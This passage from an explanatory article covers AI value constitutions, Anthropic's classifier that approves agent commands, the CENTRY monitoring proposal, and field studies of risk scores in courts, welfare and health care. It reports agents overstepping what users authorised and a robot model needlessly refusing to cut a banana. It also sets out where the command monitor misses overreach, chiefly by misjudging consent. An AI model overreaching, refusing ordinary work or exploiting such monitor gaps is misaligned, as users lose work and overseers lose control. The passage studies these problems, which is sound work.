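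The same process generated the questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, along with others based on reports of injuries from American emergency departments and on ethical dilemmas. A typical question describes a cook slicing carrots and asks whether it is undesirable to forget the guard on the slicer. People voted on the right answers, and the table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, agreed with their answers. The last column gives the results when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to follow its constitution.

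| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a top score of 84.3%, the average of the last row. In normal use, the longest constitution scored about four points higher than no constitution and slightly lower than the two lines about a good person. Its advantage appears when the model's own values are bad, because a specific rule leaves less to interpretation. Part of the gain may also come from the wording of the question, since the researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable when there was no constitution and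 whether it broke the rules when there was one.

Rules drawn only from pictures also helped with the injury questions. Six generated rules raised Gemini's agreement from 89.7% to 94.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 93.2%. The test set has only 319 instructions, 163 of them with human labels, so Gemini's gain amounts to between 8 and 16 instructions.

Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before a robot uses it. That is reasonable for a constitution of 32 rules, but one of 298,000 characters is about as long as a short novel. Reviewers would also have to predict how a model will apply each rule. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it counted as a living thing. The researchers treat the banana refusal as a failure of common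 sense, but they consider cutting the egg a moral question on which people disagree.

### A classifier that approves commands

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each risky step. Users approved 93% of these requests and paid less attention over time, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company therefore built a mode in which a classifier approves or refuses these steps instead.

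Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the user's project. For everything else, a language model compares the action with a policy that has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as deleting stored data in bulk or switching off security logs. It then checks a list of exceptions, and finally whether the user authorised the action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same program) and it tries to delete the copies on a shared server, the model should block it, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

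The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
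| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but misses roughly five more of the 52 overreaching actions. The 17% miss rate represents about nine cases, and with a sample of 52 the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 were actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. All the data came from Anthropic's staff, who may give clearer instructions than other users.

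In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged consent. It treated a remark that sounded like permission, or the user's earlier approval of a similar action, as covering an action the user hadn't agreed to. Nurses face the same difficulty when deciding whether a care plan signed on Monday covers what the patient is doing today. A better estimate of the possible damage wouldn't help the classifier judge consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

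### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly compares the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

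| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

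The task made it easy to be careless. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and each saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. An engineer looking after her own company's database would probably do better. But real users also seem to approve most requests without checking them carefully, since Anthropic says they now approve 97% of them. The study is good evidence that the classifier does better than that kind of approval, but it doesn't compare the classifier with a careful reviewer.

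The test also counted only failures to block, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test. The earlier rate of 0.4% suggests that the classifier doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different users. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If a few commands appeared many times, the 89% rate rests on much less evidence than 1,053 separate cases would provide.

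A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If, for example, the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 with the classifier, the same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with the classifier.

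Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the product, and it also commissioned the study of testers. It published the results while announcing that the classifier would become the default for most subscribers, and the same announcement reports that business users of this mode complete about 25% more code changes. Some of the other evidence comes from deliberately difficult cases supplied by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The classifier's miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for bias to explain, but an independent group should repeat the study with engineers working on their own systems, and should count false alarms too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

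### From an estimated risk to a graded response

A classifier that can only allow or block must treat a slightly doubtful action as either safe or disastrous. Claude Code has intermediate steps. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. A false alarm therefore usually means one more attempt, so the designers can accept more of them.

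Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall on the ward does 10 units of harm, and that calling a nurse does 1 unit of harm and always prevents the fall. If the robot can only call or do nothing, it should call when the predicted risk is above 10%, so it does nothing for a patient at 8%. Now suppose it can also switch on a light, which does 0.1 units of harm and prevents 30% of falls. At a risk of p, the expected harm is 10p from doing nothing, 0.1 + 7p from the light and 1 from the call, so the light is best between about 3% and 13%. The robot should now switch on the light for the patient at 8%, and also for a patient at 12%, for whom it would otherwise have called an unwanted nurse.

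In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that would adjust such interventions continually. It monitors another AI system's inputs and actions, without access to its inner workings, and predicts what should happen next. When events differ from the prediction, it estimates how far the monitored system's data, hardware or model might be responsible. Each of the three has a risk budget, the maximum expected harm it may contribute. If an estimate gets too high, CENTRY can restrict a source of data, limit computing power or change how the monitored system uses its model. It weighs the estimated risk against the drawbacks of intervening.

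Each component has its own budget. If three components each have a budget of 3 units and their risks are 1, 1 and 4, the total of 6 is within the combined budget of 9, but the third component still exceeds its own budget and requires intervention. Banerjee and Raju want all the budgets to hold throughout a coming period with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. Even an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding a budget at each step would be too high to meet that target over 100 steps.

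The proposal includes mathematical guarantees and an illustrative example. The guarantees assume, among other things, that CENTRY's estimates of the chance of exceeding a budget are calibrated. This is hard to check because nobody can directly observe how much risk a dataset contributes, and Banerjee and Raju accept that a system's behaviour alone may not show which component is at fault. An unexpected action may also be harmless, and a system that has always treated some patients badly will behave as predicted. CENTRY would learn to connect behaviour with its causes from a database of incidents, audits and experiments in which evidence supports a particular explanation. Banerjee and Raju expect this database to be small at first, and would add a new case only after later evidence had confirmed both the risk and its source.

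## Field studies of risk scores in courts, welfare and health care

Hospitals, courts and child-protection offices have used risk scores for years, so researchers can compare the scores with what later happened to people and check whether they predict what they are supposed to. With more effort, researchers can also check whether doctors, judges and social workers make better decisions when they have the scores. Public debate has mostly been about the scores themselves, but several of the more careful studies found that staff often did not follow them.

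### Cost in place of need

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

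The researchers had the software's inputs and predictions as well as data on the patients' later health and spending, a combination outsiders rarely get. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

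The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest need, and the developers used the next year's medical costs as a proxy for need. The score predicted those costs equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

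Spending explains the difference. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. The software didn't use race as an input, but any accurate prediction of cost would have underestimated how ill these patients were.

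To measure the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better predictor wouldn't necessarily select that many Black patients, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses and looked for sicker replacements only among Black patients.

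The researchers then trained three predictors in the same way on different targets. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

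An engineer could have defended choosing any of the three predictors, since each predicted all the outcomes reasonably well. But the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one predictor as with another.

Doctors could correct the score but did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

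The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the data and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence that the proxy caused most of the bias, because the target was the only thing that changed. The evidence that the new target selects patients who would benefit more is weaker. The health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, but the study didn't test whether the newly selected patients would gain more than the ones they displaced. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it will presumably be too low for people who seldom see a doctor.

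### The COMPAS dispute

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute mostly disagreed about which statistics mattered. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treats both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The results for Black and white defendants are below, with base rates calculated from ProPublica's counts.

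| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS and is now called equivant, emphasised the bottom row. Black and white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended at similar rates. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company objects that ProPublica's statistics ignore the two groups' different base rates and don't support a finding of racial bias.

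As the fairness theorems show, groups with different base rates can't normally match on all these measures. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and the equation for the false positive rate splits this ratio into three factors that multiply together. The factor due to base rates is 1.63, because Black defendants' odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high. The share of reoffenders whom COMPAS labeled higher-risk was 1.38 times as large among Black defendants. Higher-risk labels were also slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 0.85.

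So the base rates explain much of the gap, but not all. If COMPAS had flagged as large a share of white reoffenders as of black ones, with its labels still as reliable, the white false positive rate would have been about 32%. The base rates also measure arrests, so biased policing could explain part of the difference between them.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had included too many reoffenders in its data. People scored in mid-2014 had less than two years of records, so ProPublica dropped them unless they had been arrested again. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But with those error rates and the lower reoffending rate, about 52% of people with higher-risk labels would reoffend, instead of 61%.

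COMPAS was not very accurate for either group. Given two defendants, it ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Northpointe's own study reported 68% and cited a rule of thumb that 70% is satisfactory.

All of these figures describe the labels, and ProPublica could have produced much the same table even if every judge in Broward County had ignored the scores.

### Judges in Kentucky

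A 2011 law in Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Stevenson studied what followed in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using records of more than a million criminal cases. She complained that supporters and critics had argued fiercely about such tools with virtually no evidence of their effects on jail populations, crime or racial disparities.

The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. Stevenson found that this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and offences before trial increased somewhat. After allowing for regional trends, she found no change in racial disparities in detention.

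So the tool achieved little of what its supporters promised, but it also didn't widen racial disparities, as its critics had feared. Judges outside Kentucky have also departed from recommendations. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected their pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. One plausible reason is that the public hears about it when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can identify which detained defendants would have committed none.

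Kentucky also released some low-level arrestees automatically, without a judge's decision, under a programme called Administrative Release. The share released without money bail rose by 50 percentage points. These defendants faced less serious charges, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, but it suggests that a score has a much larger effect when it triggers an action than when it only advises a decision-maker.

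### Two randomised trials of the same score

Before-and-after studies like Stevenson's can mix the effect of a tool with the effects of other changes over the same period. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and co-workers avoided this by running randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence. A local formula then converts the scores into a recommendation, so each jurisdiction decides how much risk to tolerate.

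In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the PSA in randomly selected bail hearings. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases to find out how often the judge was wrong. This is hard to measure because, when the judge imposes cash bail, the data don't show what would have happened without it (the selective labels problem).

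Randomisation avoids much of this problem. In an invented example, 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the score only for the second group. The judge requires no cash from 750 people in each group. Of these, 150 reoffend in the first group and 140 in the second, leaving 600 and 610 who don't. Let U be the number in each group who would not reoffend if released without cash bail. U is unknown, but random allocation makes it about the same in both groups. The judge needlessly requires cash from U − 600 people in the first group and U − 610 in the second. Adding the people who reoffended gives U − 450 and U − 470 mistakes, so the score prevents 20 mistakes whatever U is.

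In the trial, the score made no difference to the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that replacing the judge with the recommendation would have produced worse decisions, clearly so for missed court dates and new violent offences. This was mainly because the recommendation would have required cash from more people who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

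An error rate gives a needless demand for cash bail the same weight as a failure to predict an offence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, considered other weights. It suggests that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a jurisdiction regards missed court dates and new offences as serious enough. It also found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores, although sex is not used to calculate the score.

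The Utah trial had different results. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The percentages below are calculated from the two studies' published tables.

| | Dane County, no score shown | Dane County, score shown | Utah, no score shown | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge required no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
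| PSA recommended no cash bail | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

The PSA recommended release without cash for about two thirds of defendants in both Dane County and Utah, which made it harsher than the Dane County judge and far more lenient than the Utah judges. When the Utah judges saw the PSA, they chose release about five percentage points more often, but they still required cash in about 72% of the cases where it recommended none.

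About 16% of Utah defendants without the score were rearrested within two years, compared with 17% of those with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the score probably spared some people cash bail without a large rise in crime. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to require cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, partly funded Imai and colleagues, but a comparison this simple is hard to bias in a randomised trial.

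They use the trial to argue that courts need a different kind of score. Consider two defendants who each have a 30% risk of rearrest without cash bail. They get the same risk score, but requiring cash would cut the first defendant's risk to 10% and leave the second's at 30%. If a rearrest does 10 units of harm and cash bail does 1, bail prevents an expected 2 units of harm in the first case and none in the second, so only the first defendant should have to pay.

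Their "triage score" would therefore depend on what each defendant would do under both decisions. Some people would reoffend under either decision, and some under neither. For others, bail would prevent an offence, and for the rest it would cause one, perhaps because a few weeks in jail cost them a job. A court could assign a value to each decision for each type of person, including a penalty for the regret of detaining someone harmless. The paper presents a framework but doesn't build a score for courts to use. Estimating one would require data as good as Utah's, which few courts have.

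### Calls about children in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate when a caller suspects that a child is in danger. In August 2016, the county began showing them a 1-to-20 score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records such as earlier referrals, jail stays and treatment for mental illness.

The tool is meant to protect children from harm, but the county has no complete record of harm, so the model predicts whether the child will go into foster care within two years. Caseworkers and courts make that decision, so the model is partly predicting their judgement. If they remove children from poor families too readily, an accurate model will give poor families high scores. In 2020, Rhema Vaithianathan and co-workers, who built the tool, checked its scores against hospital visits for injuries, which the county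 doesn't control, and found that children with high scores had more of them. This supports using foster care as a proxy for physical abuse, but less so for neglect, which often leaves no injury.

For the highest scores, the software calls for an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. For a period, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores, which allowed a test of whether the staff's disagreement was useful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, reported that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. The staff had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, and apparently used it well.

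Evaluators disagree about the tool's effect on racial disparities. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that if staff had followed the score alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and took the tool's limits into account. The county objected that nobody had ever used the score on its own.

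In an evaluation commissioned by the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford (2019) compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Staff became somewhat better at identifying children who needed further help, without investigating more families overall, and racial disparities in opened cases narrowed. The evaluators found no sign that staff had become more consistent with one another.

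These findings can all be true because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and co-workers compared the decisions of staff who had the tool with the tool's results alone, while the Stanford evaluators compared the same office with and without the tool. A score that would produce a wide gap on its own could narrow the gap when staff treat it as one piece of information. That benefit depends on staff feeling free to disagree with the score, so a county that punished overrides could lose it.

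Some of the disputed choices concern how the county turns predictions into the score it displays. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (2023) pointed out that the county gives a household the highest score of any child in it, so a family with five children has more chances of a high score than a family with one. They also objected to inputs such as past jail stays and mental-health treatment, which parents can't undo.

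A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado gives better evidence about the children themselves. In *Better Together?* (updated 2025), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report that children went to hospital with injuries less often when the screening team could see the score. This is one of the few risk-score trials to measure something close to the harm the principle is about, though other counties would need to repeat the trial before relying on the result.

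### The case against predictive optimization

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think the problem goes beyond any particular score. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they criticise the general practice of using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then making decisions about those individuals on the strength of the predictions. They examined eight prominent systems, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, and argue that seven objections apply to every one:

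- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it doesn't show whether the intervention would help.
- The thing developers can measure differs from the thing they care about, as cost differs from need.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the system will score.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning.
- Adjusting the algorithm can't fully remove differences in performance between groups.
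- People need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to get better scores.

They argue that the objections, though not new individually, together undermine all three justifications developers give for these systems: accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They don't say that every such system is illegitimate, but they put the burden of proof on the developer.

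The studies above support some of these objections better than others. Obermeyer's data clearly support the one about measurement, and the PSA trials show why a prediction isn't enough. Matthew Salganik and co-workers tested the limits of prediction in a large contest reported in 2020. They gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of several thousand families and asked them to predict outcomes such as eviction and a child's school grades. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables. There is much less field evidence that defendants or parents manipulate their scores, which is hard to do when the main input is a criminal record.

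Amsterdam's experience supports the objection about groups. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in June 2025 that the city had built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The first version wrongly flagged too many people with migrant backgrounds. The developers reweighted the training data and reduced the bias, but in a pilot on live applications the model wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women instead. It also did no better than caseworkers, and the city dropped it. The model failed even though Amsterdam had consulted experts and welfare recipients and tested for bias beforehand.

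Defenders of risk scores reply that critics compare the scores with perfection, when the alternative is a person who must also predict the future to decide whom to detain or which family to visit. Desmarais et al. point to decades of research in which statistical predictions of behaviour, including violence and crime, beat unaided human judgement. The finding that untrained people matched COMPAS doesn't fully rebut this argument, because participants in that experiment learned after each case whether they had been right. Most real courts lack such feedback, and when Zhiyuan Lin and co-workers removed it in 2020, the algorithm did better than the people.

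In 2018, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-workers used bail decisions in New York City to estimate the benefits of ranking defendants by a learned score. They found that it could cut crime before trial by up to 24.7% with no change in the number detained, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. These estimates come from a simulation in which judges do what the score recommends. Real courts may gain much less, as Kentucky did when it achieved four points out of a possible 37.

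Risk scores should be compared with human judgement, and listing the scores' faults doesn't make that comparison. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose rating people, machines and combinations of the two by how many of their decisions meet a given ethical standard. They note that the comparison means little unless everyone counts decisions in the same way. The PSA and Colorado trials come closest to such a comparison, and their results vary. In Dane County the judge did better than the score, in Utah the score made judges more lenient, and in Colorado the score seems to have protected children.

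A third option is to help people without predicting anything. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates in New York City by about a fifth. A court can send reminders to everyone. It makes sense to try measures like this first, and to use a score only when an intervention is scarce or harmful and someone has to choose who receives it.

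### What EU law forbids and requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Profiling here means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

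The ban's scope depends on the word "solely". A system that predicted burglary from a man's age, address and debts would be banned if the assessment used nothing else. A bail score for someone police have already arrested on evidence is more likely to be legal, though courts haven't settled where the ban stops applying. Adding a human reviewer may not make a system legal if the reviewer approves whatever it recommends. The field studies found judges and hotline staff who constantly overrode scores, so the presence of a reviewer doesn't show how much a score affects the decision.

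Scores outside the ban can still be "high-risk" under the Act. That category includes systems that police use to assess the risk of offending without relying solely on profiling. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or essential services, including health care, and systems that triage emergency patients. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

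These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the *National Law Review* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In late 2026, a welfare office in the EU can therefore use a risk score without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

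EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. To apply that test, a court needs to know how often staff depart from a score and what happens when they do. Researchers have studied both questions in Kentucky and Allegheny County.

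The high-risk duties don't specify which fairness measure to use or where to set a threshold. They require a provider to document how accurate a system is, but nobody has to run a trial to see whether it improves decisions. An office could meet every requirement while using a score that leaves its staff making as many mistakes as before, like the one in Dane County.
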